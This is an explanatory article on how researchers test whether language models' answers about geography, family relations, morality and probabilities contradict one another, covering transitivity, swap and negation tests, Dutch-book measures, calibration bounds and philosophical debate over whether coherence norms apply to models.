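# Logical consistency of language models' judgements about relations, morality and geography

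## What a contradiction between answers is

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to answer questions and hold conversations. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model's answers to related questions sometimes cannot all be true. For example, a model might answer yes when asked, in three separate conversations, whether Rome is north of New York, whether New York is north of Madrid, and whether Madrid is north of Rome.

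Nobody needs an atlas to see that something has gone wrong. "North of" compares latitudes, so the three answers amount to

latitude(Rome) > latitude(New York) > latitude(Madrid) > latitude(Rome),

which puts Rome north of itself. A chain of comparisons that returns to its start is a *cycle*. Cycles are the plainest kind of *contradiction*: a set of answers to related questions that cannot all be true, or that nobody could hold together, whatever the facts are. (The clause about holding answers together is there for moral questions, where people disagree about whether there are facts to get right.) A *factual error*, by contrast, is a single answer that does not match the world. Here an atlas would show that the third answer is the false one, since Rome lies at about 41.9 degrees north, New York at 40.7 and Madrid at 40.4. The cycle alone shows only that at least one of the three is false.

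Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible patterns of answers. If no two of the cities share a latitude, six patterns match some order of the cities, and the other two, all yes and all no, are cycles. Answering by coin flip would therefore avoid a cycle three times out of four, so one consistent set of three answers is weak evidence that a model's answers come from any ordering of the cities.

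### How a model arrives at an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. (The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To produce text, the program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next word. The random draw is called *sampling*. The program answers a prompt, the text that a user sends, in the same way. The model's training text contains many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a likely continuation of a question.

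A model may thus answer a yes-or-no question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, so a user who asks ten times should expect about one "no". If a model gives probability 0.9 to the correct answer to each question about the three cities, its favoured answers (yes, yes, no) fit the true order. But if it samples the three answers independently, it will produce three yeses with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and three noes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Both results are cycles, so 9% of rounds will end in one.

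To look beyond a single sampled answer, researchers can ask each question many times and count the answers, or read the model's probabilities directly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. The drawback is that this captures the model's answer before it has written out any step-by-step reasoning.

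The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and picks up most of its knowledge of the world in the process. *Post-training* then adjusts its behaviour using examples of instructions and good responses, people's preferences between replies, and practice on reasoning problems. Pretraining scores each prediction against the word that came next, and does not compare the answer to one question with the answer to another. As Wasson and colleagues point out about moral questions, next-word prediction does not require a model to answer by weighing the values at stake. Nor does it require a model to compare two latitudes when answering a question about Rome and Madrid.

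Because the questions are asked in separate conversations, the model by default answers the one about Madrid and Rome without any record of its two earlier answers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers whose programs call the company's Claude models, describes the standard interface as "stateless", meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation so far with every new message. The model has only that text to go on, and the developer can even insert replies that Claude never gave. A new conversation contains nothing from the old ones unless someone puts it there, as chat products with a memory feature do when they copy in notes about a user.

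### Three tests

Most of the research uses *pairwise comparisons*, questions about which of two items has more of some property. Three tests check for contradictions among the answers.

A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. A model fails the transitivity test when its answers break this rule, usually by forming a cycle, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. The *swap test* repeats a comparison with the two items exchanged, to check whether the judgement stays the same. The *negation test* pairs a question with its opposite, to check whether the answer reverses.

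| Test | Family | Geography | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If Anna is Ben's ancestor and Ben is Clara's, then Anna is Clara's | If Rome is north of New York and New York is north of Madrid, then Rome is north of Madrid | If theft is worse than lying and lying is worse than gossip, then theft is worse than gossip |
| Swap test | "Who is the grandparent, Anna or Dora?" and "Who is the grandparent, Dora or Anna?" need the same name | "Which is further north, Rome or Madrid?" and "Which is further north, Madrid or Rome?" need the same city | "Which is worse, theft or gossip?" and "Which is worse, gossip or theft?" need the same act |
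| Negation test | "Is Anna Ben's ancestor?" and "Is it false that Anna is Ben's ancestor?" need opposite answers | "Which is further north?" and "Which is further south?" need different cities | "Which is worse?" and "Which is less bad?" need different acts |

Papers use different names for the same tests. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the swap test "commutativity" and the negation test "negation invariance", while other researchers call them "symmetric" and "negational" consistency. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews work from 2019 on and finds that researchers have no agreed definition of consistency and that some of their definitions contradict one another.

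Transitivity gets the most attention because options can't be ranked consistently without it. Wasson and colleagues write *x* ≿ *y* for "*x* is at least as morally wrong as *y*". The relation is transitive if *x* ≿ *y* and *y* ≿ *z* always imply *x* ≿ *z*. If it is transitive and every two options are comparable, with ties allowed, then we can give each option a number *u* such that *x* ≿ *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*). For "north of", that number is latitude, which anyone can look up. We have no way to measure degrees of wrongness, so the moral version of the test checks only whether any such numbers could exist.

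Wasson and colleagues give the example of a model that helps to choose a military target. Three targets would serve the operation equally well and differ only in the collateral damage. Striking target A makes civilians watch enemy soldiers die, striking B damages an ally's tanks, and striking C destroys an important religious site. Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and gives a respectable moral reason each time. Each verdict looks fine on its own, but no set of scores for the targets fits all three, so the model cannot have been picking the lesser wrong on any single scale. Wasson and colleagues also recall the "money pump", an old argument against circular preferences. Someone with such preferences will accept a series of trades, each of them attractive, and end up with what they had at the start but less money.

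In the swap test, what has to stay the same depends on the form of the question. If the question is "which city is further north?", the model should name the same city after the swap. If it is "is Rome north of Madrid?", a model that answers yes should answer no after the swap. In the negation test, a statement and its plain denial can't both be true or both be false, so giving the same answer to both is a contradiction. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an older model, Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. When the test uses opposite words instead, such as "north" and "south" or "better" and "worse", answering yes to both is still a contradiction, but answering no to both may just mean that the two items are level.

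### Relations that the tests do not fit

All this works for "north of", "ancestor of", "older than" and "before", which are transitive. It does not work for "friend of", since a friend's friend may be a stranger. "Near" is not transitive either, because short distances add up. In a row of twenty villages spaced five kilometres apart, each village is near the next, but the first and last are 95 kilometres apart. A model that answers yes for all nineteen neighbouring pairs and no for the first and last villages has made no mistake. "Near" is also unsuitable for a swap test that expects the yes to turn into a no, because if A is near B then B is near A.

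Unlike "north of", "east of" can produce a cycle of true statements. Going the shorter way round the globe each time, Los Angeles is east of Tokyo, New York is east of Los Angeles, London is east of New York, and Tokyo is east of London. The cycle disappears only if the questioner fixes a starting line, for example by asking which place has the larger longitude, with longitudes west of Greenwich counted as negative.

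Many family relations combine into a different relation when chained: a father's father is a grandfather, and a mother's sister is an aunt. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested such combinations by giving models ten relationships among eleven people in four generations and asking for all the rest. One model, DeepSeek-R1, made the same person the great-grandfather of one relative and the grandmother of another. This is a contradiction even without a cycle, because the two words require different genders. Directions also combine. If A is northeast of B and B is northwest of C, then A is north of C, but this does not determine whether A is east or west of C.

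Loosely worded general statements can also make answers look contradictory when they aren't. Cheng and colleagues count it as a failure of transitivity that Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?". The last answer is wrong, but it contradicts the other two only if "a bird has wings" means that every bird does, rather than birds in general. People also give answers that seem to conflict in this way. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, the psychologists Sommer and Lombrozo asked whether all ducks lay eggs, then whether male ducks do, then whether male ducks are ducks. On questions of this type, 37.7% of the participants gave answers that were contradictory if taken literally. Of those participants, 87% attributed the conflict to how they had read the question, and only 8% to a wrong answer.

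A careful study therefore screens its questions before counting contradictions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, compared models' answers to questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". They first screened the pairs and kept the 4,834 for which giving the same answer to both questions, whether yes or no, would be a contradiction.

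### Changed answers and contradictions inside one reply

A model can also contradict itself by giving different answers to the same question. Sampling alone is enough to cause this, and an easy remedy is to ask many times and take the majority answer. Liu and colleagues measure this kind of inconsistency separately by sampling ten answers to each comparison and recording the share that agrees with the majority, which they call self-agreement. Models with high self-agreement also did better on transitivity. Some of this is expected from the arithmetic of the three cities, since a model whose answers to single questions vary will produce cycles by chance.

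Contradictions that remain after the majority vote are more interesting. Arcuschin and colleagues describe one from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model of 2025. Asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it correctly answered no 198 times out of 200. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no 126 times out of 200. Its answers to the second question varied a good deal, but the two majority answers still contradict each other. In the published replies, the model justifies its first answer by the places' hemispheres, and its second by claiming that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense.

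Models can contradict themselves within a single reply, even with their earlier answers in view. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 360 short narratives, each with a list of its events, and asked for a complete table of how every event relates in time to every other. The table covers each pair twice, once in each direction, so if the cell for interview and application reads "after", the cell for application and interview has to read "before". The two cells failed to match in 0.3% to 37.6% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of these mismatches may be errors in filling in the table, because the same models often put one symbol too many or too few in a row.

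### Inconsistent beliefs in people

People contradict themselves too, and one of the best-known examples in philosophy happens to be about geography. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), reports that he once held three beliefs about the town where he worked. He took Nassau Street to run roughly from east to west and the nearby railroad roughly from north to south, and yet he thought of them as roughly parallel. His "roughly" allowed a margin of 20 degrees. With that tolerance the beliefs cannot all be true. A street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railroad within 20 degrees of north–south must meet at an angle of at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, far too wide for "roughly parallel". (Had he meant to within 30 degrees, all three could just have been true together.)

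Lewis says that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, and that he drew on different fragments in different situations. One contained the street's direction, another the railroad's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. He uses this to explain why he did not believe all three things at once, or go on to believe whatever follows from a contradiction. When he finally put the fragments together, he kept the belief they shared, gave up the other two, and concluded that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast–southwest.

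Sommer and Lombrozo looked for such beliefs by asking 500 people sets of three questions, for instance whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. In that order, 20.5% gave inconsistent answers. In the reverse order, which brings the relevant knowledge to mind before the question about whales' hair, 8% did. When participants then saw their three answers side by side, those who had been inconsistent were much more likely than the others to want to change one. Some inconsistent answers may not reflect inconsistent beliefs, however. In a second experiment, with 274 people, 8% gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them and blamed their answers rather than the question. Sommer and Lombrozo consider this figure a very conservative estimate.

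They also doubt that fragments are needed to explain inconsistency. Beliefs about whales, mammals and hair surely belong to one topic, and if a fragment shrinks to a single statement, the idea of fragments explains little. They think inconsistency is normal because nobody can check every belief against every other, and people resolve a contradiction only when they think of both conflicting beliefs at once.

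## How contradiction differs from factual error

A model that answers yes to all three questions about Rome, New York and Madrid contradicts itself, yet two of its three answers are right. A model that answers no, no and yes gets every question wrong without contradicting itself, because its answers fit a possible north-to-south order of Madrid, New York, Rome. Consistency and correctness are therefore separate properties of a set of answers, although a set of entirely correct answers cannot be contradictory when the questions have factual answers.

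| | Every answer right | At least one answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Yes, yes, no | No, no, yes |
| Contradictory | Impossible | Yes, yes, yes |

Contradictory answers cannot all be right, because the facts do not contradict each other. A contradiction therefore proves at least one error.

A model can answer every question wrongly without contradicting itself. Suppose it reverses the correct answer to every "north of" question. Its answers then rank any number of cities in the reverse of their true order, which creates no cycles. The model also passes the swap and negation tests, because it reverses the answers to the swapped and negated questions too.

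Moral judgements can contradict each other whether or not there are moral facts that make them true or false. For example, nobody could consistently hold that theft is worse than lying, lying is worse than gossip, and gossip is worse than theft.

### Counting errors without an answer key

Someone who does not know the right answers can still count contradictions, and the count sets a minimum for the number of errors. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 pairs of questions of the form "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where no two places share a latitude. In each pair, one correct answer is yes and the other is no. If the model gives the same answer to both questions, the researcher knows that exactly one answer is wrong without knowing which. If this happens in 20 pairs, at least 20 of the model's 200 answers are wrong.

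The other 80 pairs have one yes and one no each, so the model is either right twice or wrong twice in each pair. If it is wrong twice in *k* pairs, it makes 20 + 2*k* errors in total, which can be anything from 20 to 180. Its accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the word "flip" for a pair in which the model is wrong about both statements. One of their pairs states first that 61 is smaller than 72, then that it is larger. A model that accepts both statements has certainly made a mistake. A model that accepts only the second has made two, but someone who cannot do the arithmetic could not tell its answers from correct ones. They also prove that the minimum cannot rise without some assumption about which statements are true. Swapping the true and false statements in a pair turns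 two right answers into two wrong ones without changing anything the researcher observed.

Gorbett and colleagues care about this distinction because companies often use one language model to check another, and treat agreement as a sign that an answer is correct. If two models each accept both statements in a contradictory pair, they share an error. The researchers tested 15 models on pairs built from several datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% false. The gap grows as models become more consistent, since a model that has learned to accept exactly one statement in each pair never contradicts itself, however often it accepts the false one.

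All this assumes that exactly one statement in each pair is true. Gorbett and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails if both statements are true or both are false. Arcuschin and colleagues screened their questions for this reason.

A similar bound holds when a model compares every pair of items in a list. If removing all the cycles requires reversing at least *m* answers, then at least *m* answers are wrong, because reversing only the wrong answers produces the true order, which has no cycles.

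The number of cycles is a poor substitute for *m*. If a model compares ten cities and its only mistake is to place the southernmost north of the northernmost, each of the eight cities in between forms a cycle with those two, so one error produces eight three-city cycles. If its only mistake is about two cities next to each other in the true order, such as New York and Madrid in the list of three, the error produces no cycles, because the answers still fit an order with those two swapped. A model that errs only on close comparisons may therefore look very consistent. Finding *m* exactly takes a lot of computation for long lists. A quicker check is to look for cycles that share no comparisons, because five of these mean that at least five answers are wrong.

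*m* also cannot exceed half the comparisons. For any order of the items, each answer agrees with either that order or its reverse, but not both. One of the two orders therefore agrees with at least half the answers, and reversing the remaining answers removes all cycles. Contradictions alone can thus never prove that a model is less accurate than random guessing between the two options.

### Consistency scores that include accuracy

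Some published "consistency" scores count a pair of answers as consistent only if both are correct. Radouane and co-authors use a paired score of this kind for geography. It is a reasonable measure of reliable knowledge, but it mixes contradiction with factual error. Consider two imaginary models that each answer 100 pairs of "south of" questions:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both answers right | 50 | 50 |
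| Pairs with both answers wrong | 50 | 0 |
| Pairs with one right and one wrong | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy over 200 answers | 50% | 75% |
| Pairs free of contradiction | 100% | 50% |
| Pairs scored as "consistent" | 50% | 50% |

Both models have the same score in the last row, although one never contradicts itself and the other does so in half the pairs. Readers can check whether a low "consistency" figure was computed with an answer key. If it was, the figure includes errors that involve no contradiction.

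### Persistent mistakes

Mistakes can also help show whether a model answers from a single picture of the world. Correct answers are weaker evidence, since two separate pictures will agree wherever both are correct. *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) therefore examines whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, makes the same mistakes when the prompt changes. The mistakes persisted across phrasings and languages, but substantially different prompts that rely on the same underlying information often gave inconsistent results.

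The persistence of the mistakes suggests that they come from what the model has learned rather than from random sampling or unlucky wording. The model could have a picture of the world that is wrong in places, but the evidence fits equally well with a large collection of separately learned statements, some of them false, that the model can match to a question in any language.

The disagreements are harder to explain if the model has a single picture of the world. A model might say in every language that Rome is south of Madrid, but give Rome the higher latitude when a user asks for each city's coordinates. A single map, even a bad one, would give the same order both times. David Lewis's fragments would produce this pattern, with consistent answers within each fragment and conflicts between them. But the model may instead have one picture and make mistakes when working out answers from it,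 with different mistakes for different kinds of question. Wolfram and Schein conclude only that GPT-4o's responses "may not reflect a single universal world model".

Some researchers judge a world model by its consistency and set correctness aside. In *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) describe a model that has seen only economic data from 2020 and may give the same outdated answer about 2023 however a user words the question. They count this as a sign of a coherent picture. Their definition requires a model to respond alike to prompts with the same intent and differently to prompts with different intents. This definition is close to the part of the test that GPT-4o passed. A model that put Rome, New York and Madrid in a cycle in every wording would meet the requirement to respond alike.

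Newer models do better on questions that differ in more than wording. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used three tasks: deciding whether patients need a test for kidney disease, finding the werewolf from transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per task, they asked a model 16 questions about the same uncertain event, some requesting a probability and others a decision or a bet. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, accounts for all 16 answers.

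For the most capable language models, the number inferred from one type of answer predicted the other type well, putting two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is good evidence that a capable model's probabilities, decisions and bets about one event come from a common estimate. It does not test whether estimates for different events are consistent with each other, as transitivity requires of latitudes.

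### Bets that lose whatever happens

Probabilities for different events can also contradict each other, and betting can measure by how much. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. Treating these as fair prices, the forecaster will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and exactly one of them pays out, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. If both probabilities were 0.4, the forecaster would lose 20 cents by selling both tickets at 40 cents each.

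The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that no Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this into a measure. They play the part of a bettor who trades against a model's stated probabilities and looks for the largest guaranteed profit. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gives to event *i*, and *b*ᵢ the bettor's stake on it, negative for a bet against. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j*, and 0 if not. The measure is

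profit = max over *b* of [min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)], with Σᵢ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The inner minimum is the bettor's result in the worst outcome, and the limit on stakes keeps the profit finite. In the rain example, the bettor splits one unit of stake between the two tickets and makes 0.1. The profit is also the smallest amount for which changing each probability by at most that amount can make them coherent. In this example, both probabilities change from 0.6 to 0.5, an adjustment of 0.1 each. A plain yes to both questions amounts to giving each a probability of 1, which yields a profit of 0.5.

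Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on share prices. They chose 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 cases. In each case, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for probabilities for the next one. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, such as "in the lowest range" or "not in the lowest range". They asked each question in a separate session. With many variations of the prompt, they collected 365,100 answers.

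In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either of the two. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833, but it is 0.0334 higher. Betting a third of a unit on each event at these probabilities gives a certain profit of about 0.011.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For Mistral, at least one of the 14 probabilities typically needed to move by about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Accuracy probably varied less partly because tomorrow's share prices are hard for anyone to predict. The more coherent models were also usually more accurate,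 with a rank correlation of 0.91. But Andrews and Sarkar warn that coherence is not the same as accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

Sampling explained little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Adding questions that linked two stocks made its forecasts less coherent. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as the user having had coffee that morning, also made them less coherent, and some increased the profit about tenfold. Asking all 14 questions in a single prompt reduced the profit almost to zero.

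In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found the same contrast with forecasting questions about politics, technology and other public events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the models' answers broke the laws of probability in more than half the scenarios for most pairings of model and law. Within one conversation, failures fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the laws of probability but do not keep the same set of estimates across conversations.

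### A minimum for calibration error

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time, and so on for every other probability. Checking this normally requires knowing what happened. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, shows how incoherence can establish a lower bound on calibration error even when the outcomes are unknown.

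In the simplest case, a model's probabilities for rain and for no rain each average 0.6 over many days. If it rains on a fraction *f* of the days, it stays dry on 1 − *f*. A calibrated model's average probability for an event equals the event's frequency, so *f* and 1 − *f* would both have to be 0.6, which is impossible. The two gaps, 0.6 − *f* and 0.6 − (1 − *f*), add up to 0.2 whatever *f* is, so the calibration error averaged over the two questions is at least 0.1. Kato's theorem extends this to any set of logically related questions and gives the largest lower bound on calibration error that the answers can support.

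Kato tested four predictors, including a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on two sets of classification questions. Only seven of the eight pairings of predictor and question set continued after a pilot. Those seven had calibration errors provably above zero, with minimums ranging from 0.029 to 0.194.

Neither a minimum of zero nor a lack of cycles shows that a model's judgements are correct, because consistent judgements can still be wrong. For example, a model that always gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain a probability of 0.1, in a place where it rains one day in ten, is coherent but badly calibrated.

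A model can be incoherent every day and still be calibrated on each question. In one of Kato's counterexamples, it rains on half the days, and the model gives rain a probability of 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones. It gives "no rain" a probability of 0.5 every day. Both sets of answers are calibrated, because the rain answers are always right and half the days are dry. But the two probabilities add up to 1.5 on wet days and 0.5 on dry ones. Andrews and Sarkar's measure would show a profit of 0.25 every day, so their figures are not calibration errors, and they do not present them as such.

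### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

The arithmetic so far concerns a language model's answers, and it holds whether or not the model believes anything. Philosophers also ask whether a model that contradicts itself has failed to do something it ought to do. A *coherence norm* is a requirement such as not believing both a statement and its denial. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of not being rational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break norms that apply to them, while a toaster is arational because the norms don't apply to it.

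On one view, contradicting itself is not necessarily a defect in a model that has had only pretraining. Beliefs aim at truth, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false, while there is nothing wrong with imagining, falsely, that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. The internal states of a pretrained model aim instead to predict text, which contains contradictions, unlike the world people learn from. A model that gives a high probability to both a statement and its denial may therefore be predicting text well.

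Hofweber and colleagues think post-training can change this if it rewards truthful answers, because the model's internal states then acquire truth as an aim and the norms apply. They acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be close enough to the truth.

Applying the norms to degrees of belief, or *credences*, requires a way to measure a model's credence in a statement. One measure is the probability that the model assents when asked whether the statement is true, divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. If a model says yes with probability 0.45, no with 0.15 and something evasive with 0.40, its credence is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

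They then use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce for why credences should be coherent. Someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whatever the weather. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The coherent pair is closer to the truth whether or not it rains, so anyone who aims at truth has a reason to prefer it. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is closer to the truth in every possible case.

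Goldstein (2024), in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models cannot live up to such norms, even with well-behaved probabilities. Suppose a model spreads its probability over four rankings of the options A, B and C, none of which contains a cycle:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A over B over C | 0.4 |
| B over C over A | 0.2 |
| C over A over B | 0.2 |
| C over B over A | 0.2 |

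A beats B in the first and third rankings, which have a total probability of 0.6. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability. If the model gives the most likely answer to each question, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Goldstein attributes the problem to how models choose. They pick the most likely description of a choice, while a rational agent weighs how good each option is. He raises a similar objection to Hofweber and colleagues' credences. He argues that beliefs combine with desires to produce action, whereas these probabilities produce answers without any desire.

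"Never" is too strong, because if one ranking had a probability above 0.5, every favoured answer would follow it and there would be no cycle. Goldstein responds to this kind of worry by saying that training pushes models to spread their probability more widely. He also accepts that the argument mainly concerns separate conversations, and suggests that an agent might exist within a single conversation even if the underlying model is not an agent. Incoherence nearly disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all their questions together, which fits this suggestion well.

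A deeper disagreement is over whether a model needs coherence to have beliefs at all. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model can have credences that break the laws of probability, and that this counts against its rationality. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, list coherence among four criteria for saying that a model represents beliefs, alongside accuracy, uniformity and use. If coherence is part of having beliefs, a sufficiently contradictory model has no beliefs, rather than irrational ones. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in the models it examines, but treats coherence as a matter of degree and departures from it as something to study.

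Even if the norms do apply, contradictory answers do not show that a model is breaking them. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness has two standards to meet. When it contradicts itself, it may have failed to be coherent, or it may have correctly learned the contradictions in its training text. Telling these apart requires knowing how contradictory the training text is, and this is not known for today's large models.

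## Comparisons and other relations

The easiest way to look for contradictions in a set of comparisons is to draw them as a *graph*, a diagram of points and arrows. Each item is a point, and each answer is an arrow from the item the model picked to the other one. If a model answers that Rome is north of New York, an arrow runs from Rome to New York. A cycle is then a route along the arrows that leads back to its start.

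A computer can search for such routes by following arrows one at a time and recording the path. If an arrow leads to a point already on the path, the program has found a cycle. At a dead end, it steps back and tries the next arrow. If it has tried every arrow without returning to a point on its path, there is no cycle, and the items can be arranged in a single order with every arrow pointing the same way.

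When the model has compared every pair, counting wins does the same job. Five items without a cycle must have four, three, two, one and no wins, so two items with equal wins are enough to reveal a cycle. The wins also give the number of three-item cycles. In any group of three without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others, and an item with *w* wins does this in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 groups. Among *K* items, therefore,

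three-item cycles = *K*(*K* − 1)(*K* − 2)/6 − Σ *w*(*w* − 1)/2.

If each of five items wins twice, there are 10 − 5 = 5 such cycles.

Checking for cycles of more than three items is necessary only when some comparisons are missing. Suppose a model ranks A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If it has also compared A with C, either answer creates a three-item cycle. Ranking A over C creates a cycle of A, C and D, and ranking C over A creates a cycle of A, B and C. If the model has compared neither A with C nor B with D, the contradiction can be found only by checking all four items together.

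### Three scores and their chance levels

Liu and colleagues turn the three tests into scores between 0 and 1. For a list of *N* items, they are:

- transitivity(*K*) = groups of *K* items without a cycle ÷ groups of *K* items sampled
- swap score = pairs with the same judgement in both orders ÷ all *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs
- negation score = comparisons that the opposite question reverses ÷ all *N*(*N* − 1) comparisons, with each pair counted in both orders

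They report transitivity for groups of five items. A list of 16 contains 4,368 such groups, so they sample at most 1,000, which keeps the sampling error within about three percentage points.

A transitivity score means little without knowing what random answers would achieve. *K* items have *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs with two possible answers each, which makes 2 to the power *K*(*K* − 1)/2 patterns of answers. Only *K*! of them match a ranking. A model that answers by coin flip therefore avoids a cycle with probability

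*K*! / 2^(*K*(*K* − 1)/2).

| Items in the group | Patterns of answers | Rankings | Chance of no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |

(Liu and colleagues give the number of patterns as 2^*K*. This must be a misprint, since five items would then have 120 rankings but only 32 patterns.) Scores for groups of different sizes are not comparable, because a transitivity of 80% is barely better than chance for groups of three but far better than chance for groups of five.

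Even a fairly accurate model would score badly if its errors were random. Suppose it gets each comparison right with probability 0.74, independently of the others. A ranking that reverses *d* of the ten pairs then has probability 0.74^(10 − *d*) × 0.26^*d*, and summing over all 120 rankings gives a 23% chance of no cycle. Models with about that accuracy score above 90% in practice, so their errors must follow some pattern. The errors may fall mainly on close pairs, the model may have a stable ranking that differs from the correct one, or it may be responding to the order in which the question lists the items.

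### A model that always picks the first item

Liu and colleagues build the graph by asking about each pair of items once, always putting the item that comes earlier in the list first. If a model always picked the first item in each pair, whatever the items were, every arrow would run from an earlier item to a later one. Its answers would then match the order of the list, and it would get the highest possible transitivity score without comparing anything.

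A model that always picks the first item fails the swap test, because its judgement changes on every pair when the order is reversed. It also fails the negation test, because it picks the same item as both the better and the worse one. Randomising the order of each pair would also reveal the problem, because the model's answers would then be random and its transitivity would drop to the chance level.

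| Score | Answers by coin flip | Always picks the first item |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, groups of five | 12% | 100% |
| Swap | 50% | 0% |
| Negation | 50% | 0% |

Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. If every question asks whether the item higher on the list comes later in time than the other, a model that always answers yes is perfectly transitive. A high transitivity score is therefore good evidence of a ranking only if the swap score is also high.

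### Ten models in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested ten models on three tasks. In the first, the model chose the more coherent of two summaries of a text. The task used 100 texts with 16 summaries each. In the second, the model chose which of two passages was more relevant to a question. The 21 questions were about recent matters, and each came with 20 passages from a Google search. In the third, the model judged whether one event in a short story happened after another, with the events listed in scrambled order. This task used 70 stories with at least seven events each. People had already judged the summaries, passages and events, so the researchers could also measure how often each model agreed with the human judgements.

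The models were mostly small ones from 2023 and 2024, along with GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V2. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the ten when they answered directly. (Most transitivity scores were lower when the models reasoned step by step first.)

| Task | Agreement with people | Transitivity, groups of five | Swap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 57.5–73.8% | 82.5–96.2% | 52.8–78.1% | 48.9–84.9% |
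| Search results | 57.5–65.7% | 68.1–95.1% | 55.5–86.7% | 39.4–89.2% |
| Story events | 60.2–73.5% | 86.2–97.2% | 56.0–91.9% | 49.7–91.1% |

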